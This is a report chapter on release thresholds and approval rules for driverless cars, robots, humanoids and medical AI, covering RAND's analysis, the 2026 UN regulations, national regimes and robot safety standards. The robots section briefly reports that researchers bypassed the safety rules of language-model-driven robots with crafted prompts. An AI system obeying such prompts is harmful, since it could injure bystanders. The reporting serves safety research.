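The strongest objection to long testing is that people die while they wait for a safer technology. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to estimate how many in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

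RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of their scenarios for the United States:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10 percent better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later progress | About 90 percent better by 2035 | Already nearly perfect at release |
| Share of travel reaches 80 percent | After 40 years | After 30 years |
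| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures, and early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in all of them. This is largely because they assumed that the cars learn from driving, so a larger fleet improves faster. They considered it implausible that cars could improve quickly without widespread use.

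The early scenario is already out of date as a forecast, because Americans could not buy a driverless car in 2020. The comparison can still be sound with later dates. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the report.

The study is an argument against a very high pass mark, though people sometimes misread it as an argument against testing. A regulator who wants to release cars once they are 10 percent safer must first establish that they are. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted method for doing this.

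It is also very hard to show that an automated car causes fewer deaths than a human driver. According to Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a car would have to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 99 percent confidence that it was safer than a human driver. Koopman and Widen report that human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies were then claiming perhaps one to three million miles each.

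Companies have since gathered much more evidence. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo has much lower rates of injury and property damage than human benchmarks, but that it is too early for a firm conclusion about fatal crashes. This weakens the case for keeping Waymo's cars off the road, at least where Waymo has collected its data. It does not show that an untested competitor's cars are safe, because their software may drive quite differently.

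Koopman and Widen also object to who bears the risk. If a company releases an immature car so that it can learn, today's road users face extra danger for the benefit of later ones. Future lives matter too, but today's road users did not volunteer for the danger. Because every car in a fleet may run the same software, one defective update could also cause a cluster of severe crashes, and a forecast that assumed steady improvement would then be wrong.

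Early release could slow the technology down. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash might halt the whole industry, possibly causing the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Even if people have a right that systems be tested first, delay still does harm. The people whom human drivers kill also have a right to life, and the state has a duty to protect them, so a regulator who takes rights seriously cannot count only the victims of driverless cars. A further year of testing that would teach the regulator almost nothing is hard to justify to the people who will die that year in crashes caused by human drivers.

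### Two ways to set the threshold

Someone who cares only about net benefit would release a system if they expected it to reduce total harm, but someone who starts from rights would also ask who is harmed and whether the risk can be justified to them.

Suppose 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 60 of them car occupants and 40 pedestrians. The city can license one of two driverless fleets. With fleet A, 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians would die each year, and with fleet B, 50 occupants and 38 pedestrians.

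Fleet A saves 20 lives a year and fleet B saves 12, so the net-benefit view favours A. A looks unacceptable on Hansson's condition because it makes pedestrians who never ride in the cars less safe. B makes both riders and pedestrians safer. But eight more people die every year under B than under A, and defenders of the rights view have to accept that.

The experts who advised the European Commission in 2020 chose the stricter principle. Their first recommendation, as Koopman and Widen report, was that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. Koopman and Widen regard lower total harm as necessary but not sufficient.

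Breaking traffic rules can also matter apart from how many people it harms. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a hypothetical car that rolls through stop signs whenever the junction appears clear. The paper predicts that people would still consider the risk unreasonable even if this reduced rear-end collisions and improved safety overall.

Several thresholds lie between these positions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions comparing the cars only with unimpaired drivers, or even aiming for no losses that are the car's fault.

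| Threshold for release | View that best supports it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths in the long run, even if more at first | Net benefit | Today's road users pay for later safety |
| Fewer deaths than with average drivers | Net benefit | Danger may shift to pedestrians |
| Fewer deaths than with unimpaired drivers | Either | Delays cars that already beat the average |
| No group of road users worse off | Rights | Excludes some cars that would save more lives |
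| No crashes for which the car is at fault | A strict rights view | May be unattainable |

A low threshold can also weaken the incentive to improve. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) found it sensible to allow cars that are safer than the average driver, but noted that manufacturers might then make them only as safe as required. The public may demand much more. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, in which cars four to five times as safe as human drivers might be tolerable, but broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

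A chatbot has no obvious human counterpart to compare it with, as a self-driving car does. It might comfort a million lonely people and leave a hundred others seriously worse off. The comfort might outweigh the harm on a net-benefit view, but on a rights view the developer would have to explain to those hundred people why they were exposed to the chatbot, and saying that it was never tested on anyone in distress would be a poor explanation.

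## What must be shown before a driverless vehicle may be sold or used?

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the first two international rules for vehicles that can drive with no human ready to take over. They require manufacturers to show nearly the same things. Regulation No. 185 requires a public authority to approve a vehicle design before anyone may sell it, but a country that applies the Global Technical Regulation can still let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

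The forum is the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, although China, Japan and the United States also take part. Both rules cover automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that can continuously perform the whole task of driving. Some need a person in the vehicle who can take over on request, and others do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, choosing the destination and planning the route do not count as driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum also amended about ninety older regulations so they can apply to vehicles without traditional driver controls.

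### One set of demands under two treaties

The forum adopted a pair of rules because its members belong to two vehicle treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, national authorities issue type approvals and recognise each other's. The 1998 Agreement provides common technical requirements that each country enforces in its own way, so it also suits countries such as the United States, which has no type approval.

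A company that wants to sell a robotaxi for city streets in a country that applies Regulation No. 185 would have to convince the approval authority that the robotaxi complies. Other countries that apply the regulation would then accept that approval without repeating the work. If the United States wrote the Global Technical Regulation into its own law, the company could run the same tests, write the same documents and declare for itself that the robotaxi complied.

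Mutual recognition spares companies much duplicated testing, but one authority's mistake can spread to many countries, so the competence of the first authority matters a great deal. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle rules, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also covered authorities that only receive an approval. The United Kingdom answered that they covered only those that grant one.

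A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object, the regulation will enter into force on 30 January 2027. News reports differed on when the rules would take effect. UN News (2026) expected it to happen in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

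The Global Technical Regulation has no comparable date. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the forum's vote formally establishes such a regulation. Each party is then expected to start incorporating some or all of it into national law, and a party that cannot do so must tell the forum why. The regulation has therefore existed since 24 June 2026, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country adopts it.

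| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who decides before sale | A type-approval authority | Depends on national law; it can be the manufacturer |
| Effect in other countries | They recognise the approval if they apply the regulation | None |
| Date | In force on 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object | Established on 24 June 2026; binding only through national law |

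### From the company audit to the road tests

A manufacturer must first have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, or what happens when a supplier changes a camera. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, reviewed the draft for NHTSA and noted that it did not specify how often audits must take place and was unclear about auditors' qualifications. Like the management certificates discussed earlier, a good audit shows that a company is well organised but does not show that its cars drive well.

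The manufacturer then describes the operational design domain, the conditions in which the driving system is supposed to work. For the robotaxi, this might be mapped streets in one city, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, in any weather except snow. A wider domain requires testing more situations, so manufacturers have a reason to keep it narrow. But a narrow domain has more limits, and the robotaxi must detect when it is about to cross one. If snow begins to fall during a trip, it has to bring itself to a safe state, for example by stopping at the side of the road.

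Evidence about driving comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Each makes up for a weakness in the others:

- In simulation, engineers can run a dangerous situation thousands of times with small variations, but the results are only as good as the simulated world.
- On a track, they can send a dummy child out from behind a parked van and measure where a real car stops. They can stage only a limited number of such scenes.
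- On public roads, the car meets things nobody thought of staging, and real people bear the risk.

Because so much evidence may come from simulation, the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible. One way is to repeat track tests in the simulator and compare the results. If the real car takes 14 metres to stop on a wet surface and the simulated one takes 11, the simulator makes the car look safer than it is in every test that depends on its model of wet braking. The authority checks the simulator too. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft even asked for the qualifications of individual simulation staff, and argued that assessors should check whether the outputs are reliable.

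The same trade group pointed out that the draft does not specify how much testing is enough. A minimum mileage could not easily serve as the standard, because proving safety by driving alone would require enormous distances.

### What goes into a driving safety case

The safety case brings all this evidence together. In the draft on which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation commented, it has three parts. The first is a system description, which covers what the robotaxi consists of and where it may drive. The second is a safety concept, which explains how the design deals with hazards, for example with a second braking circuit in case the main one fails. The third is an argument made up of claims and evidence.

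The argument starts from the claim that the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. Part of such an argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops for people who step into the road | Track tests with dummies and simulated variations | The dummies are all upright, and nobody tested a person who has fallen |
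| It stops safely if a main sensor fails | Engineers disconnect the sensor during track tests | The sensor gets dirty and gives wrong readings instead of none |
| It never drives in snow | Road logs and simulated snowfall | Snow settles on the road after the sky has cleared |
| It obeys traffic rules | Road trials and a database of local rules | The city changes a rule and the database is out of date |

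These claims correspond to areas that the draft covers, which Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, lists as normal driving, critical situations, failures, and what happens at the edges of the operational design domain. The draft also expects manufacturers to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations. A safety case is useful partly because it gives an assessor specific claims to challenge. Nobody would notice if a pile of test reports left out people lying in the road, but a written claim about people in the road would prompt an assessor to ask whether it covers them.

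Manufacturers must also have an independent reviewer assess the safety case, but the draft did not make clear whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation, partly because outsiders would need access to trade secrets. An internal reviewer may know the system better, but the company pays their salary and may want to release the product by a certain date.

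Companies also need a way to decide when a safety case is good enough for release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* treats this as a judgement about the risk that remains after all the engineering work. It proposes twelve criteria, in areas that include system safety and cybersecurity. Because there are several criteria, a company cannot use an excellent crash record to excuse poor protection against hackers, but somebody still has to decide what is adequate under each one.

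### Checks by the authority, and after release

An authority that has read the safety case can run its own confirmatory tests, on a track or on the road. It might pick a few claims that look weak and check whether the robotaxi behaves as the manufacturer predicted. In the Global Technical Regulation, these tests are optional for each country. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft did not precisely define the scenarios and that authorities might repeat the manufacturer's tests. But repeating some tests helps an authority find out whether the manufacturer's results can be trusted, and it would learn less if manufacturers knew all the scenarios in advance.

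The vehicle must also carry a data recorder, so that investigators can find out what the driving system was doing before a crash. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the association of European car suppliers, warns that storing more data than necessary would raise costs. Recording also creates a privacy problem, because a robotaxi's trip records may show where its passengers went.

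After release, manufacturers must promptly notify the authorities of critical occurrences, report significant ones soon afterwards, and periodically describe broader trends. The draft's threshold for reporting included injuries that need "medical attention", and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation feared that this would cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports worried more that reports would contain too little. It wanted companies to state how many miles their systems had driven, since ten crashes in a million miles is a rate 100 times higher than ten crashes in a hundred million.

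Crashes are rare, so regulators would also like to learn from near misses. At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, the European Commission presented research on possible early warning indicators, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The researchers used recordings of ordinary driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They checked how well individual measurements separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. If a fleet's cars kept getting closer to the traffic ahead, regulators could therefore notice before anyone was hurt. It remains to be shown whether these measurements work as well for software as for human drivers.

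### The competent and careful human driver

The draft required a driving system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", a stricter benchmark than the average driver. This partly answers the question of which human drivers to compare systems against, which Germany's ethics commission left open in 2017.

The German trade magazine Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* describes the UN approval rules' demands on driving ability as modest. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68 percent of American adults thought safety standards should be stricter for autonomous vehicles than for traditional cars.

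Assessors can apply the benchmark in two ways, which can give different results. One is to take a single situation and ask what a careful driver would have done. An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, contains a model for this. When another car cuts in, the model driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. If the model driver could not have avoided the crash, the assessor would not count it against the system. This seems lenient towards a computer that can react much faster than a person.

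Alternatively, the assessor could compare injury rates over a whole service. Suppose a robotaxi always brakes in time for children but also brakes for shadows, so that cars often run into the back of it. It might pass every staged test with a child and still injure more people than careful drivers do. Conversely, a car with an excellent overall record may handle one rare situation terribly. A good safety case would need both staged tests and overall injury rates.

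Neither UN instrument sets the benchmark as a single number. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. One reason is that the same rules have to cover vehicles that face very different dangers, such as a lorry on a motorway and a shuttle in a city centre. Another is that the science is unfinished. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls a measurable human benchmark an active area of research, and quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist".

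A limit on deaths per million kilometres could also give false comfort. It would look precise, but before release the manufacturer would have to estimate the figure, mostly from simulation. The manufacturer would still need a safety case to show that the estimate was reliable.

### Is the standard too vague?

American carmakers and consumer advocates both told NHTSA in February 2026 that the benchmark needed objective criteria. Consumer Reports also asked for independent assessment of safety cases, warning that they might otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposed review before release, saying it amounted to type approval, and doubted that any country had the technical capacity to review in such depth.

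The less a rule specifies, the more skilled its assessors have to be. Measuring headlights against a fixed limit takes an instrument and some training, but judging a safety case may require an understanding of machine learning, simulation, traffic law and human behaviour. Manufacturers can probably offer people with that knowledge better salaries than the authority can. If authorities recognise each other's approvals, companies might also apply to whichever one is least demanding.

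The carmakers also objected that some requirements were too absolute. The draft says the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and must comply with traffic rules. They argued that no driving system could be certain to meet the first requirement, because sensors can be blocked, people are unpredictable and physics limits how quickly a vehicle can stop. They also objected to the second, because American traffic law varies from place to place and often calls for judgement. They suggested using the draft's more general principle that there should be no unreasonable risk. This is not much easier to measure than the standard of a careful driver, but it is already the legal definition of vehicle safety in the United States.

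In the same comments, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation called other parts of the draft, such as the rules on simulation staff, too prescriptive. The two complaints are compatible because the text is fairly precise about how a manufacturer must organise its work but imprecise about how well the car must drive. These comments concern a draft, but most of the objections probably still apply. The last changes to Regulation No. 185, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists, were mostly editorial, apart from amendments on fallback and data recording.

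After Regulation No. 185 was adopted, British officials also found that some of its requirements have no matching assessment and that some assessments match no requirement. They listed these in a paper for the October 2026 meeting in Sydney. An authority could be unsure whether it may refuse approval to a vehicle that fails an assessment with no matching requirement.

Japan asked how the procedure can deal with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such systems depend less on detailed maps and may respond more flexibly to traffic. But it is difficult to see why they act as they do, or to reproduce a mistake and trace its cause. A safety case for a conventional system can make separate claims about detection and braking, each with its own evidence. If one model does both, much of the evidence has to come from watching how the whole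 car behaves.

Defenders of the rules mostly answer that a flexible standard is better than none. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted them, told Xinhua that the rules break a deadlock, as earlier predictions of widespread automated driving had not come true (Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026)). The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run state licensing offices, told NHTSA that it supported the focus on performance rather than prescriptive requirements (AAMVA (2026)). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also supported adoption, despite its many objections. The motoring federation FIA was more cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of a framework that regulators should revise as they gather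 evidence from the roads.

The missing detail is due to come in a guidance document, which the working party has drafted to help authorities and manufacturers interpret both instruments in the same way. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That is about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect, so the first authorities to receive applications may have to work from a draft.

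### Europe and Britain

National rules differ mainly in who decides before release and in whether that person has to look at driving at all.

| Place | Who decides before release | What must be shown | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A type-approval authority | Test results, safety documentation and safety management | In force |
| United Kingdom | The government | Driving at least as safe as that of careful and competent people | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 |
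| United States | The manufacturer | Compliance with general vehicle standards | In force, with voluntary guidance under revision |
| California | State agencies | Readiness for each stage of testing and use | In force |
| China | The national authorities | Compliance with a mandatory standard for driving systems | Published, applies to new types from July 2027 |

Four years before the UN, the EU adopted a much like procedure in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs type approval of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission explains in the recitals that driving systems are too complex to assess with performance tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risks to occupants and other road users. Manufacturers also need a safety management system. The regulation remains in force and was last consolidated in March 2026.

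Unlike the UN instruments, the original EU text also included an indicative figure for acceptable risk. A footnote suggested, based on European accident data, that one death per ten million hours of operation could be acceptable for market introduction. At an average speed of 50 kilometres an hour, that is one death per 500 million kilometres. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it, so the figure is a starting point for discussion between the company and the authority.

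Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation as a self-driving vehicle in addition to the usual approval of its construction. To qualify, it must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, which avoids the absolute wording that American carmakers disliked in the UN draft.

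The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer overall as a result. Vehicles could meet the first aim but not the second if, for example, people gave up trains for cheap robotaxis. Total road deaths might then rise even if each robotaxi drove better than a careful person. A company must also take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, so the person inside is not blamed for the software's mistakes. The government has planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

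### The United States and California

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a driverless car before it is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). A company can therefore take an ordinary car that meets the standards, add a driving system and truthfully certify the result without anyone outside the company examining how it drives. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, but mostly after the vehicles are on the road.

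Federal rules restrict unusual vehicle designs more than unusual software. Some federal standards assume a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a manufacturer that leaves these out needs an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. A driverless vehicle that keeps them may not need an exemption.

NHTSA also plans a rule on how to assess the performance of driving systems, but it has said that the metrics needed for such a rule are missing. In the meantime it is working on voluntary guidance, which manufacturers would not be legally required to follow. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on topics for the guidance, with a deadline a year later. Possible chapters include safety cases, safety management and driving in work zones.

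The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would go further by requiring developers to have a safety case, a written explanation of why their system is safe. In return, carmakers could sell many more unusual vehicles, because the bill would raise the limit on exemptions to 90,000 vehicles a year. The benefit to the public would depend on whether anyone outside the company had to agree with the safety case. In November 2026, *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* still found no unified federal framework for certifying driving systems.

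The federal government requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving systems. NHTSA (2026) has asked to continue this requirement for three more years in streamlined form, which it expects to reduce the burden on companies and focus reporting more on safety-critical information.

Because federal law leaves many of these questions unsettled, states decide whether driverless vehicles may operate on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits in stages, with one for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, when the public can use the vehicles. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. At each stage the state can review what happened in the previous one, and it can suspend a permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise.

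Staged permits suit a technology whose safety is hard to establish in advance, because an unexpected fault hurts fewer people in a fleet of fifty cars than in a fleet of fifty thousand. They are not type approval, since a California permit only lets a company operate in California, and a neighbouring state may require more or almost nothing.

### China

China has chosen more specific requirements. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for automated driving systems. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) describes it as a binding minimum for market access that replaces a voluntary 2024 standard. The new standard covers Level 3 systems, which may hand control back to a person, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their operational design domain. It applies to passenger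 and goods vehicles but not to automated parking.

New vehicle types must comply with the standard from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Before the standard, China dealt with such vehicles case by case. The authorities had already granted conditional approvals for Level 3 vehicles, according to Cheng (2026) in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*.

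Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests during development and maintain safety procedures throughout a product's life. These requirements resemble the UN approach, which China helped to shape. In Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), the industry ministry says the national standard covers all the core technical content of the Global Technical Regulation and is more detailed. It sets separate minimum requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, calls for more training and information for users, and adds a uniform set of test scenarios.

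Uniform scenarios partly address the complaint that the UN rules are vague. When two manufacturers' cars face the same staged cut-in, the manufacturers, buyers and regulators can compare the results. But manufacturers who know the scenarios can tune their software to them, so authorities would benefit from keeping some of their own tests undisclosed.

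## What must be shown for robots, medical AI, aircraft and weapons?

Delivery robots, eye-scan software, aircraft and missiles can all act without direct human control, but their developers must meet very different requirements before release. In the EU, most robot makers can declare their own products safe. Medical AI usually needs review by an outside body, aircraft need a certificate from a public authority, and armed forces test and approve their own weapons.

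### Robots

From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will govern most robots sold in the European Union. It replaces a directive from 2006. It does not cover road vehicles, aircraft, weapons or machines built for the police or the military. Other product laws cover many household appliances, so a robot vacuum cleaner may fall outside the regulation.

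The regulation requires manufacturers to list the hazards of their machine, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as a child riding on a hospital delivery robot. They must estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be. They must then remove each hazard by design if they can, protect people from it if they cannot, and warn users about any remaining risk. The regulation does not prescribe a fixed set of tests.

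An autonomous machine whose behaviour can evolve must not act outside its defined task and movement space. A manufacturer might test this by checking whether a robot leaves through an open ward door. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and learning must not change its settings in ways that could be dangerous. The manufacturer must reduce the psychological stress of dealing with the machine. Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

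A list in the regulation's first annex determines who judges the result. Manufacturers can assess unlisted products themselves, including most robots. Sensors that detect people are listed, so manufacturers can assess them alone only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. But if a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", a notified body must always take part.

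Suppose a delivery robot uses a laser scanner to stop for people. With conventional software and a suitable standard, the scanner's manufacturer needs no outside check. If the software is self-evolving, the manufacturer must choose whether a notified body examines a specimen of the design, approves and monitors the company's quality system, or checks every unit. If the learning system is built into the robot instead of sold separately, the compulsory outside check covers only that system, not other parts such as the wheels or the drug cabinet.

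The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. If the term covers only systems that keep learning after release, few products would need a notified body, because most machine-learning models stop learning once their developers release them. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a broader reading based on what a system can do, which would include some models trained entirely before release. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit if more products needed them. There is still a safety argument for its reading, because a model that no longer changes can fail in ways its developers did not foresee. However, a manufacturer can at least test the same fixed model that customers will receive.

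The group drafting official guidance on the Machinery Regulation had not fully agreed on its text about AI safety functions by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation*, a page from a maker of compliance software. On 5 November, the expert group approved four other chapters on subjects such as seat belts and vibration. Some manufacturers may therefore start 2027 without knowing whether they need a notified body, and booking one late could delay a product by months.

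The EU has also changed how its machinery rules fit with the AI Act, an overlap that Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) called confusing in *Embodied AI*. An amending regulation, which ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* dates to 27 July 2026, removes machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. According to the text from the Council of the European Union, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half, robot makers will have simpler obligations but fewer AI-specific rules.

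### What robot standards test

Because the law is general, manufacturers look to technical standards for measurements and limits. The international standards organisation, ISO, publishes the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, which covers both the robot and its installation in a factory. If a robot arm works beside people without a fence, engineers can drive it into a spring-mounted sensor and measure the force and pressure of the impact. The limits vary by body part. A 2016 ISO specification limits steady pressing to 140 newtons on the chest and 65 newtons on the face.

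The pressure limits came from experiments that measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so they are a poor guide to how a robot could harm a frail patient or a small child. Engineers also test whether safety functions still work after a fault, for example by disconnecting a wire and checking that the arm stops.

A separate standard covers personal care robots. ISO (2014) lists three types:

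- Mobile servant robots, which move around and do tasks such as fetching objects.
- Physical assistant robots, such as a powered frame that helps someone walk.
- Person carriers, which transport people.

Each type of robot has different hazards. A walking frame that pushes a knee too far could injure its user without hitting anyone, so measuring collisions would not be enough. A second edition of the ISO standard, whose final draft is awaiting approval, covers service robots in homes and businesses. It sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots, and covers the reliability of safety functions in more detail than the first edition.

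These measurements mostly concern how a robot moves, but a robot run by a language model can also be dangerous because it misunderstands something. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. They also report that researchers have used carefully worded prompts to get around the safety rules of commercially available robots, which could let an attacker direct a robot to hit someone. A robot that passes every force test could still be vulnerable to such prompts. Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification for these machines, partly because existing robot rules are poorly suited to systems that keep learning.

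### Humanoids

IEEE (2025), an engineering association, points out that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active balancing. Cutting the power to such a machine is usually the safest response to a fault. A humanoid robot needs power to keep its balance, so switching it off could make a heavy machine fall on someone nearby.

The Machinery Regulation was clearly written with stable machines in mind. After a normal stop, the motors must lose power, unless they need it for operational reasons and the machine monitors that it is still stopped. An emergency stop must not create additional risks. A humanoid's manufacturer could perhaps meet these requirements by having the robot crouch or sit before it loses power, but would then have to show that the robot can do so on a slope, while carrying a box, or after a motor has failed.

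Existing standards also leave a gap for mobile robots that actively balance in industrial settings. According to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, the industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance, and the personal care robot standard excludes industrial settings. Companies were already using balancing robots when the proposal was written.

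The new ISO standard is now a committee draft. It covers balancing robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement, but only in industrial environments, so it will not set safety requirements for humanoids in homes. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier in the working group, reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so manufacturers can expect the finished standard around mid-2028.

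Manufacturers of humanoids can assess their robots themselves, even though no suitable harmonised standard exists, because humanoids are not on the regulation's list. Hand-fed circular saws are on the list, so a manufacturer that makes one without following a suitable harmonised standard must involve a notified body. Humanoid manufacturers would also need a notified body if a self-evolving system performed a safety function, and keeping a heavy robot upright is arguably a safety function. The European Commission can add humanoids to the list if it finds that they pose a serious inherent risk. The lack of standards would then count in favour of compulsory outside assessment.

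### Medical AI

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

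The developer tested the system in the setting where it would be used. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues described the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none with a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten American primary care sites. Ordinary staff photographed the patients' eyes after brief training. Experts at an independent reading centre judged more detailed images of the same eyes without knowing the software's answers.

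Complete results were available for 819 people. The software detected 87.2 percent of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity), against a target of 85 percent set in advance. It correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without it (its specificity), against a target of 82.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true value could still have been below the target.

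These percentages have different consequences in different clinics. If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software would find about 87 of them and miss 13. It would also send about 84 healthy people to a specialist, so nearly half of the referrals would be unnecessary. That may be worthwhile where most patients would otherwise have no eye examination at all. The trial did not measure whether the patients kept their sight, which would have taken years.

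What a developer must show the FDA today depends on how new and how risky the product is:

- A developer can show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This route is called 510(k), and most AI devices take it.
- For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, the developer can request a De Novo classification. IDx-DR took this route.
- The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires the strongest clinical evidence.

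The FDA's decision on IDx-DR created a new category, so later eye-screening systems could use the 510(k) route if they met the category's special requirements. Developers must provide clinical results, including sensitivity and specificity, from the conditions in which people will use the system. They must also measure how much the results vary between operators and cameras, and test whether their training enables staff to use the system properly.

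Other medical AI has often reached the market on weaker evidence. In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper, Eric Wu and colleagues found that 126 of 130 AI devices had been evaluated only on previously collected data. Developers can use old scans to test whether software recognises a tumour, but not whether a hurried nurse will take a usable picture or a doctor will ignore the warning. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that developers report results for relevant groups of patients and plan how to monitor performance after release. Developers may take a different approach if they can justify it.

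In the EU, organisations called notified bodies assess medical software, rather than a central agency like the FDA. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, which requires this assessment. The class rises if a wrong answer could cause serious or irreversible harm. The manufacturer compiles a clinical evaluation, the notified body examines the evidence and issues a certificate, and the manufacturer then declares conformity and attaches the CE marking. The AI Act will add requirements for many of these devices from August 2028.

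### Approving updates in advance

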